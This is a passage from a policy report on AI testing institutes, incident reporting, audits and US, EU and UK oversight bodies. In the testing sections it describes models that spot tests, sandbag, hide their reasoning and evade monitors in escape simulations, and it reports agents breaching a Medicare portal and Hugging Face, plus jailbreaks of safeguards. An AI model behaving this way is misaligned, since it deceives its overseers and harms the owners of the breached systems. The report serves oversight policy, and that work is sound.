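However, a developer's own staff may use a model for months before customers see it, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent incidents during that time. The model could write code for the company's security systems or help to train its successor, and a thief could steal it. The coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and asked for more testing before both internal and external use.

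Testing before internal use is harder to define, because developers keep changing a model while they train it. Testing every version would overwhelm any institute. A more practical rule could require a test before a model gets access to the internet or to important company systems, and another after a large jump in ability.

The European Union's AI Act may leave a gap here because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers disagree about how much internal activity the exemption covers.

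### Power to block or only to advise

When Britain launched its AI safety institute in 2023, the government said that the institute was not a regulator and did not aim to designate any AI system as "safe". An institute that only advises can report a worrying but uncertain result without having to defend it in court. Developers may also be more open with testers who cannot stop a launch. If the institute does not certify models as safe, companies have less excuse to drop their own precautions.

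But a developer can ignore advice, and a company that has promised investors a launch date has a strong incentive to do so. Senate negotiators therefore wanted a draft bill to include a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) describes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Blocking a model because of one test result would often be a mistake, because most models are probably not catastrophically dangerous. If 20 of every 1,000 models were, a test that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones would flag 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones. Only 14% of the flagged models would be dangerous.

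A second test with the same accuracy, but independent errors, would raise that share to about 57%. It would also raise the number of dangerous models missed from 4 to about 7. This suggests a short compulsory pause after a first alarming result, followed by a different kind of test. Officials could reserve a longer block for models that fail both tests, or whose first result is so serious that waiting for a second would be reckless.

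The institute can test models while a minister decides whether to block their release. That lets the institute report its evidence without also having to weigh the effect on jobs or on competition with China. The minister should have to explain in writing any decision to allow a release against the institute's advice, since they could otherwise ignore the evidence.

A badly written statute could protect the public less than no statute would. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

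### What to publish

Publication lets other experts find errors in a test and makes it harder for a developer to misrepresent the result. The network's members agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others, in principle, to repeat the work. They also want headline findings that a non-specialist can understand.

Full publication could help attackers. A report that explained how to bypass a model's safeguards against biological weapons would be dangerous until the developer fixed the flaw, and perhaps afterwards, since the same technique might work on other models. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test, because later models may learn the answers in training. Canada's institute recommends publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding such details.

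A mandate could require the institute to publish a summary within a set period after the test, for example 60 days, with an extension if a serious flaw remains. The developer could ask for redactions to protect security or trade secrets, but the institute should make the final decision. If developers could veto publication, the public would mostly see favourable results.

### Independence

An AI safety institute needs to be independent of the companies it tests and of politicians who want those companies to win the AI race. Independence from politicians is harder to secure, because an elected government pays the staff and has a legitimate interest in what they find.

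The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that officials at CAISSI, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House does need to hear about dangerous models, and informal reporting does not prove that anyone has changed a finding, but it leaves little record of who asked for what. If CAISSI later cleared a model that the president wanted released, outsiders could not tell whether its staff had been free to object.

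The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, told Congress that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had failed to act on its own data before the 2025 collision near Washington. The NTSB could say this partly because it is not part of the FAA. An AI safety institute could have similar protection if its director served a fixed term, sent findings to the legislature and the executive at the same time, and kept a record of every request to change them.

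Private testers would not necessarily be free from outside pressure. Under a House draft from June 2026, the Commerce Secretary would appoint the centre's director, who would license private verification organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Officials could therefore use the licences to put political pressure on testers, and a developer that chose and paid its tester could apply pressure too.

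The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing. That argument would weaken if the number of developers grew to 50.

### Staff and budget

The Institute for Security and Technology also argues that a testing requirement is only as strong as the centre's capacity to carry out the tests. If testers can't keep up, officials have to delay every release or let some models through untested.

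Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would have to provide the money each year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

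The budget the institute needs depends heavily on its mandate. As a rough estimate, suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each test takes ten people four weeks. The institute would then need 800 person-weeks a year, or about 18 full-time testers, costing about $7 million at $400,000 each, including overheads. Examining one internal model per developer every month as well would take another 2,400 person-weeks, or about 53 testers, and add $21 million. The total of $28 million, excluding computing, is already more than the bill would authorise.

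These staffing figures are guesses, but legislators can repeat the calculation with better ones. For comparison, the British government announced £100 million in initial funding in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute. Salaries are a particular problem because AI companies compete for the same people. A hiring cap seems a poor way to save money because testing costs so little compared with the models.

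### The main bodies in December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is part of a government department. Its strength is technical expertise, but it has worked through voluntary agreements with developers and so has depended on their willingness to take part.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, has much stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need its approval before each release, so it might not act until a model is already in use.

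The international network has no power over developers. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to its mission statement (2024), members planned to share research, work towards common testing practices and possibly run joint tests. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member.

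| Body | Basis | Access to models | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Voluntary agreements | Advice only |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Commerce Department; executive order of June 2026 | Formally voluntary | No formal power under the order, though the administration may apply pressure |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Compulsory if the Commission demands it | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine its provider |
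| International network | Agreement among its members | Through its members | None |

The network's new name should not matter much if its members keep testing for the same dangers. Its most useful work is fairly technical. In July 2026 it completed its first guide to best practice, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, elicit a model's abilities and keep proper logs. If institutes in London and Singapore use the same settings, a developer cannot easily dismiss a bad result as a quirk of one laboratory. Smaller countries can also use good results from elsewhere without repeating every test.

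### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would make testing compulsory in the United States. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte first introduced in July. Hashim and colleagues compared the three proposals.

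| | SAFE | MONITOR | FRONTIER (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Models must meet government safety standards | The government must approve a model before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support | Two Democrats and one Republican | Introduced by a Democrat | Led by a Democrat; talks with Obernolte continue |

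All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

SAFE handles timing best because its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external use. Working inside a company would also let them see problems early and talk to the engineers. But after a year in the same office, an evaluator may begin to think like a colleague or hope for a job there. Regular rotation and a waiting period before evaluators could join the company would reduce that risk.

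MONITOR has the clearest rule, since a model can't be released without approval. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible if a mistake could be catastrophic. It also makes testing capacity more important, because a shortage of testers would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. FRONTIER would probably be the easiest to adapt, but without a binding standard, testers have to judge developers largely against the developers' own promises.

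Beyond testing, SAFE would let the centre require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. Compulsory testing is a modest measure, but a strict limit on capability growth would be close to a moratorium, which does not count as modest.

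SAFE's biggest weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If effective computing power grows fourfold each year, as Carl Shulman assumes, it will grow eightfold in that time. The centre needs time to hire testers and write standards, but Congress could require developers to give the centre access within 90 days and let the standards follow later. Otherwise the Secretary might have to decide whether to order an emergency halt with very little evidence from the government's own tests.

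### What testing has changed

The best public evidence that government tests change models comes from 2025. In July the American centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use websites on a person's behalf. Its testers found two security flaws. An attacker who also tricked the AI model could use them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

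The UK institute tested the safeguards that OpenAI had built to stop people using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological weapons. OpenAI said that the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to engineering fixes or further training of the filters. Anthropic said that government testers found a general method for getting round its safeguards, and that it then redesigned the underlying system so that related attacks would also fail.

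These examples give limited support for testing. Outside testers found problems that capable companies had missed, and the companies fixed them quickly. But the accounts come from the developers, who chose what to publish and had good reason to present the work as a success. The flaws were also ones a company would want to fix anyway, so the examples do not show what a developer would do if a finding threatened an important launch, which is when compulsory powers would matter most.

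No one can yet calculate how much such fixes reduce the probability of catastrophe, because an attacker might have used another method anyway, or the developer might have found the flaw a week later. Institutes could improve the evidence at little cost by recording every test, along with the developer's plans beforehand and any changes afterwards. If developers changed 25 models after 40 tests, but had already planned ten of those changes, testing could have caused at most 15.

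### What a test can miss

A model can pass a safety test without giving any dangerous responses and still give many in real use. If 300 attempts to provoke a dangerous response all fail, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such responses at about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 dangerous responses. The bound applies to real use only if the test requests resemble real ones and the model behaves the same way in both settings.

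A model may not behave in real use as it does in tests. Bengio and colleagues found that models have increasingly learned to distinguish the two. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every time. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but they can't be sure that a model no longer detects the difference.

Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the best ways to catch this. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, where a tester may find a remark about being tested or a plan to hide something. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this method is becoming less reliable. Frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulations where researchers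 told models to escape from a weakly secured environment, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

Testing is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model breaks into a realistic simulated power grid, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, the testers may have failed to elicit it, or the model may have deliberately underperformed. Officials should treat an alarming result as much stronger evidence than a reassuring one, especially when testing for loss-of-control risks.

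A mandate can allow for this by giving testers the right to repeat a test when better methods appear, or when users discover an ability that the first test missed. The institute could also ask developers to keep earlier versions of a model, so that testers can find out when a worrying behaviour began. If a developer changed its training and the model's reasoning became harder to read, the institute could compare the two versions and ask the developer to reverse the change before release.

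## Requiring AI developers to report incidents and accept audits

A government tester may have only a few weeks with a model, but the developer and its users work with it every day, so they are usually the first to know when something goes wrong. A reporting duty gives the authorities some of that knowledge, and an external audit checks whether the developer's account of its safety is accurate.

### Seven choices in a reporting system

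*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It breaks the design of a reporting system into seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone responsible | NASA runs a system for pilots that exists only for learning |
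| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, staff, users, victims; regulators or other bodies | Farm workers, doctors and poison centres all report pesticide injuries |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or violations of rights | Few systems accept both safety and rights reports |
| How far it went | A flaw, a flaw exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Aviation and nuclear power collect near misses |
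| Compulsion | Voluntary or required by law | Hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes names from pilots' reports |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot regulate airlines |

A reporting duty that covers only AI developers would miss many complaints about harm, unless app companies had to pass them on. Someone harmed by an AI system will probably complain to the company whose app they were using, which may be running another developer's model. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, and a government agency only 10% of the time.

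A single place to report incidents also helps. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and forwards each one to the right agency. A similar centre for AI would spare developers from working out, during an emergency, which regulator is responsible.

Legislators have most trouble defining an incident. If the definition is too broad, officials receive more product complaints than they can handle, and if it is vague, companies exploit it. American carmakers, unsure which documents about defects they had to hand over, told investigators that defects did not exist or had nothing to do with safety. One later recalled its cars for the fault it had disputed.

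Exemptions cause similar trouble. Some US states excused companies from reporting a data breach if the stolen data were encrypted, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI law that exempted incidents "during testing" would probably encourage the same behaviour.

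Deadlines are easier to get right. Wei and Heim suggest that a developer could send a short notice soon after discovering a severe incident and add details after investigating. The authorities can then decide whether they need to respond, and the developer has no excuse to delay reporting until it understands everything.

### Confidential and public reports

Incident reports can help an industry learn or help the public hold companies responsible, but one system rarely does both well. People have good reason to keep quiet about a mistake if they expect a fine for admitting it, but nobody can use a report to punish a company if the report can't be traced to it.

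The best-known confidential reporting system is in aviation. NASA has run it since 1975 because pilots are more willing to confide in an agency that cannot punish them than in their regulator, the FAA. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA can use the reports in enforcement only in exceptional cases. The system has received more than two million reports.

Such systems mostly collect near misses, which are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If AI had two harmful incidents and 600 near misses a year, a compulsory system limited to actual harm would produce at most two reports, while a confidential channel that caught a tenth of the near misses would produce 60.

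A confidential channel can miss most incidents and still be useful. Suppose one flaw causes 20 near misses a year across the industry, and staff have a 10% chance of reporting each one. The chance that at least one report reaches the authorities is about 88%. But the number of reports would be a poor measure of how common the flaw was, and reports might rise only because staff had come to trust the system.

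Compulsory reporting has benefits of its own. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10% on average, possibly because the companies took more care to prevent breaches.

Voluntary systems can also fail. American railways copied the aviation model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than like railways. AI developers compete fiercely and dislike sharing technical details. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. A regulator that worked as closely with developers as the FAA does with airlines might also start to protect them.

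The sensible approach is to create two reporting channels. Developers would have to report serious incidents to a regulator, which would publish at least a summary naming the company. Staff and developers could report near misses in confidence to a body without power to punish them, such as a testing institute that only advises. This protection should not cover anyone who uses the confidential channel to hide an incident they are legally required to report.

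### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California passed the first American law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments agreed afterwards to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois has since followed with a law with the same parts, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares the California and New York laws.

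| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers, on similar thresholds |
| What they publish | A safety framework, reviewed every year, and a transparency report before each release | A safety framework |
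| What counts as an incident | Theft of a model or loss of control over it, if someone dies or is hurt; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | A definition broadly modelled on California's |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to life | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
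| Protection for staff who report | Employees whose work concerns these risks | None of its own; general labour law applies |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The safety framework explains how the developer assesses and manages such risks. FPF's *California's SB 53* notes that the framework must also cover risks from models that the developer uses only internally, though developers may redact trade secrets and security details. The transparency report summarises the risk assessments and describes the role of outside evaluators in them.

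Developers report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. Members of the public can report incidents there too. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, nobody can obtain the developers' reports under public-records law, and the agency publishes only an anonymised yearly summary. Large developers also send the agency a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

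SB 53 requires developers to report incidents but keeps the reports confidential, which is unusual compared with other industries. Customers cannot compare developers' records because the yearly summary does not name the developers. The law also collects few reports of near misses, since most of its incident categories require actual harm.

Some of this results from late amendments. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they limited some types of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, and removed contractors from the protection for staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the final version for covering so few people. An engineer who happens to see a dangerous incident outside their own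 work may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

California's $1 million fine is small for the companies involved. It is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. The European Union's maximum fine would be a little over $15 million for the first company and $600 million for the second. California's fine would hardly influence a large developer that fears losing customers, although fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit by the attorney general might do more damage than the fine.

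### Putting SB 53 into practice

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's implementation, describes the law's approach as a bargain. The state trusts developers, which have most of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then verify what the developers say.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the California law holds developers to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from staff and suspicion. Singer and colleagues view the law more favourably, but they also want California to strengthen its system of outside evaluation and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

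A year after the law passed, they still treat some basic questions as open, including which companies it should cover. A revenue threshold sensibly spares small businesses, but it could also give lighter duties to a new company that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing. A threshold based on computing power would cover that company, but would become less useful as training grew more efficient.

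It is also unclear how detailed a framework has to be. The law enforces a developer's own promises, so a developer that promises less is harder to catch breaking its word. For example, a promise to "take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to violate, while a promise not to release a model until an outside team has spent four weeks trying to break its safeguards is easy to check. Without a minimum level of detail, the developers that write the most careful frameworks face the greatest legal risk.

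The Office of Emergency Services must also decide which reports to handle first. It can see how large a fire is, but an AI developer may at first report only that a model behaved strangely and that engineers are investigating. The agency could sort reports by simple facts such as whether the model is still running, whether it has reached systems outside the company and whether other developers' models might share the fault.

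Outsiders know little about how well this works, because the agency's first yearly summary is not due until 2027. Singer and colleagues are well placed to judge but not entirely detached, since one of their contributors now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an online portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not find out until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

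SB 53 probably did not require a report. The breach caused no known death or injury, and its minor effects fell far short of $1 billion in damage. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, even if no harm results, but this would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) found the same gap after an OpenAI hack, and reported that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thought the narrower law was a mistake. Even if the Medicare breach had qualified, SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report it to California but would not have required anyone to tell Australia.

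The 72-hour deadline in New York's RAISE Act would not have helped, because the Act was not yet in force and its definition of an incident is similar. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but those reports go to European authorities, and the Commission could not enforce the duties until August. The EU Act's disputed exemption for testing might also apply, because the unauthorised access that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed mostly began in tests, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

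Ordinary data-breach laws fail for a different reason. They generally require the organisation that holds the records to report a breach, which it cannot do if it has not noticed one. Here the developer of the intruding agent was better placed to know about the breach.

A more useful rule would apply whenever a developer's model enters someone else's computer system without permission, even during a test and even if it does no harm. The developer would have 72 hours from discovery to tell the system's owner and the developer's own government, which could alert the owner's government if the system is abroad. If OpenAI had discovered the breach in June, Australia would have heard by early July at the latest. The rule would also have to require developers to check the logs of autonomous agents regularly, or they could postpone discovery by not looking.

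In October, without writing a rule, the US government told AI companies to report and fix rogue behaviour immediately. The instruction came from its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces it to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of its leaders is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

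The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so a company has to guess what counts as late, and whether a few unwanted visa forms are as reportable as a breach of a health database. The task force could settle much of this by publishing a one-page form with examples. SB 53 lets California accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, so a good federal form could spare developers from filing the same report twice.

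### The White House accord and external audits

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page safety accord with President Trump. Under the accord, as Mascellino describes it, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all three layers and makes sure that problems are fixed.

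This arrangement resembles financial controls at large companies. Its main strength is that the board can learn of problems through more than one channel. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff's concerns about model security went unheeded for months before an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who spoke to those staff and reported directly to a board committee might have made the concerns harder to ignore.

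The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended in its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that watches over model safety; a contract with an outside auditor; a public plan, with dates, for technical controls |
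| End of January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those controls; if possible, a first compliance review by a committee of independent directors |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor little access for six months and still have met its own deadline. The wording on the board committee is even weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have it meet.

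Companies face no legal penalty for missing a deadline. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Journalists will notice if a company has hired no auditor by January, and the administration could pressure the company informally. Both kinds of pressure work less well on audit quality, because outsiders can more easily see whether a company has an auditor than whether the auditor did a good job.

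California's SB 53 may offer an indirect way to give the promises legal force. The law holds large developers to their published safety frameworks, so a company that wrote the accord's audit into its framework, with a date and a minimum level of access, could face a penalty if it didn't follow through. A company that intended to keep its promises under the accord would have little reason to refuse to add the audit.

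Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). In a Federal News Network commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules that would also stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both work in an industry that would gain from such rules, but the problem they describe is real.

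Suppose each of five audit firms independently had a 70% chance of finding a serious weakness. If a developer could get a preliminary opinion from all five, there would be an 83% chance that at least one had missed the weakness, and the developer could hire that one. If somebody else assigned the auditor at random, the chance that the auditor would miss it would be 30%.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a more independent system of auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers arranged for auditors to be assigned at random, paid from a central fund and checked by repeat measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and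 the factories polluted less. An AI model is much harder to measure than a factory's pollution, so repeat checks would be less reliable, but central payment and random assignment would be no harder to organise.

California is building part of such a system. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, and a developer that passes one of their audits can use it as evidence if later sued over harm. The approval criteria are due in May 2027. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors with standards for independence, but not until 2029, more than two years after the first auditors under the accord should have started work. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

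That could change, as Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September for recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting. The state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

An audit also needs a clear subject. Under the accord, auditors would assess whether a company's controls work, while the White House statement in December described an auditor who would monitor model safety. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its testing procedure without learning whether the model is dangerous. To judge the model itself, the auditor would need the same kind of access as a government testing institute, and staff able to use it. The contract should state whether the company is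 paying for an audit of its controls or of the model, and the auditor should publish at least that part of the contract.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Newsom's decisions on AI bills reflect a long argument about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out an approach in which the state starts with rules that bring in evidence, such as disclosure, outside assessment and incident reports. SB 53 later followed this approach.

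The usual argument for this order is that an early, detailed rule may entrench a mistake. A law that listed required tests in 2024 might now make developers run tests that every frontier model passes. Companies would also build compliance departments around the list, which would make it harder to change. AEI likewise calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

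*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that demands for evidence can become a reason for delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research while they resisted regulation. A high standard of proof also favours action on risks that are easy to document over action on those that are new or rare. In AI, the companies that might face regulation hold much of the evidence.

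Waiting for direct proof of a catastrophic risk makes little sense because, as with nuclear weapons, years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. The evidence has to come from tests, near misses and smaller incidents, and governments will see little of it unless someone has a duty to collect and share it.

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that wants evidence-based policy should first adopt rules that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such rules. Like the California experts, they would support incident reports and outside scrutiny now, without waiting for a disaster. The remaining dispute is over how long a government can keep gathering evidence before it has to set binding standards.

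Disclosure may also produce poor evidence. Moses thinks developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important facts, including incidents. If that is right, a government could collect such reports for years and grow more confident without learning much about the actual risks. Audits are the obvious remedy, but California required disclosures first and still does not require audits.

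The events of 2026 made the wait-and-see position harder to defend. Singer and colleagues write that once-hypothetical risks are now serious and documented, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. Someone who asked in 2024 for proof that a model could do this on its own now has it. But a sceptic can reasonably reply that none of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and ask for evidence that a model could cause one.

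Legislators could limit this argument by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough. For example, a disclosure law could make outside audits compulsory if developers report three cases in one year of a model breaking into other people's systems. Developers would then have a reason to hide the third case, so the law should also require audits if an inspector or a journalist finds an unreported case.

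## Getting a measure adopted and keeping it working

A law can make audits compulsory after a third incident, but the audits will happen only if somebody has written the rules, found the money and trained the staff. Two American efforts to make Russia's nuclear weapons less dangerous show how much depends on this work. The first ran for more than twenty years, but the second never opened, even though three American administrations negotiated over it.

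### From proposal to practice

A measure needs a design detailed enough for an official to carry out, down to who pays for repairs. It also needs an official who is responsible for it and can get other departments to act. Leaders have to focus on it long enough to approve it, and someone has to fund it. Once adopted, the measure needs upkeep, which for nuclear weapons could mean decades of tests, repairs and training for new staff.

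These steps can happen in a different order, and years may pass before a leader notices a good design. In AI policy, most of the money goes to design. In a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Dickens gives a quick estimate that spending on getting AI safety measures adopted is less than 10% of spending on research. Dickens also cites a count based on LinkedIn profiles that found three times as many people researching AI governance as advocating for it.

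### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In August 1991 hardliners failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The country was breaking up, and it was unclear who would control its nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator, wanted to spend part of the American defence budget on securing them. His first attempt met a "firestorm of opposition", according to NTI (2012), an organisation Nunn later co-founded. Some senators told him they could not explain a vote for it in a one-minute sound bite.

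A Harvard study helped change their minds. Ashton Carter and his colleagues had worked out where the Soviet weapons were and how the government might lose control of them. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, paid for the study. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* describes how the foundation's president, David Hamburg, arranged for Carter to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator who specialised in foreign affairs. The MacArthur Foundation funded other meetings between senators and experts.

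In November 15 senators asked for up to $500 million to help the Soviets control and dismantle 15,000 weapons spread over four republics, as the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’* reported. Nunn later said, in remarks published by the White House, that he and Lugar built a consensus within three or four weeks of hearing Carter's report. The Senate approved their amendment 86 to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it in December, less than four months after the coup and about two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

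The law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million. According to the Cato Institute, the money came from the Pentagon's existing operations and maintenance accounts, so Congress did not have to provide more. The programme also had committed officials in charge. Carter and William Perry, who had travelled to Russia and Ukraine with the two senators in 1992, joined the Pentagon the next year and could run the programme they had helped to design.

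Over two decades the programme grew and spread to other departments. For the 2013 fiscal year, the Obama administration requested about $880 million for such work in the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. By the programme's own count, it helped to deactivate more than 7,500 strategic warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. The United States also helped Russia to guard its warheads, better track its nuclear material and build a plant for destroying chemical weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015).

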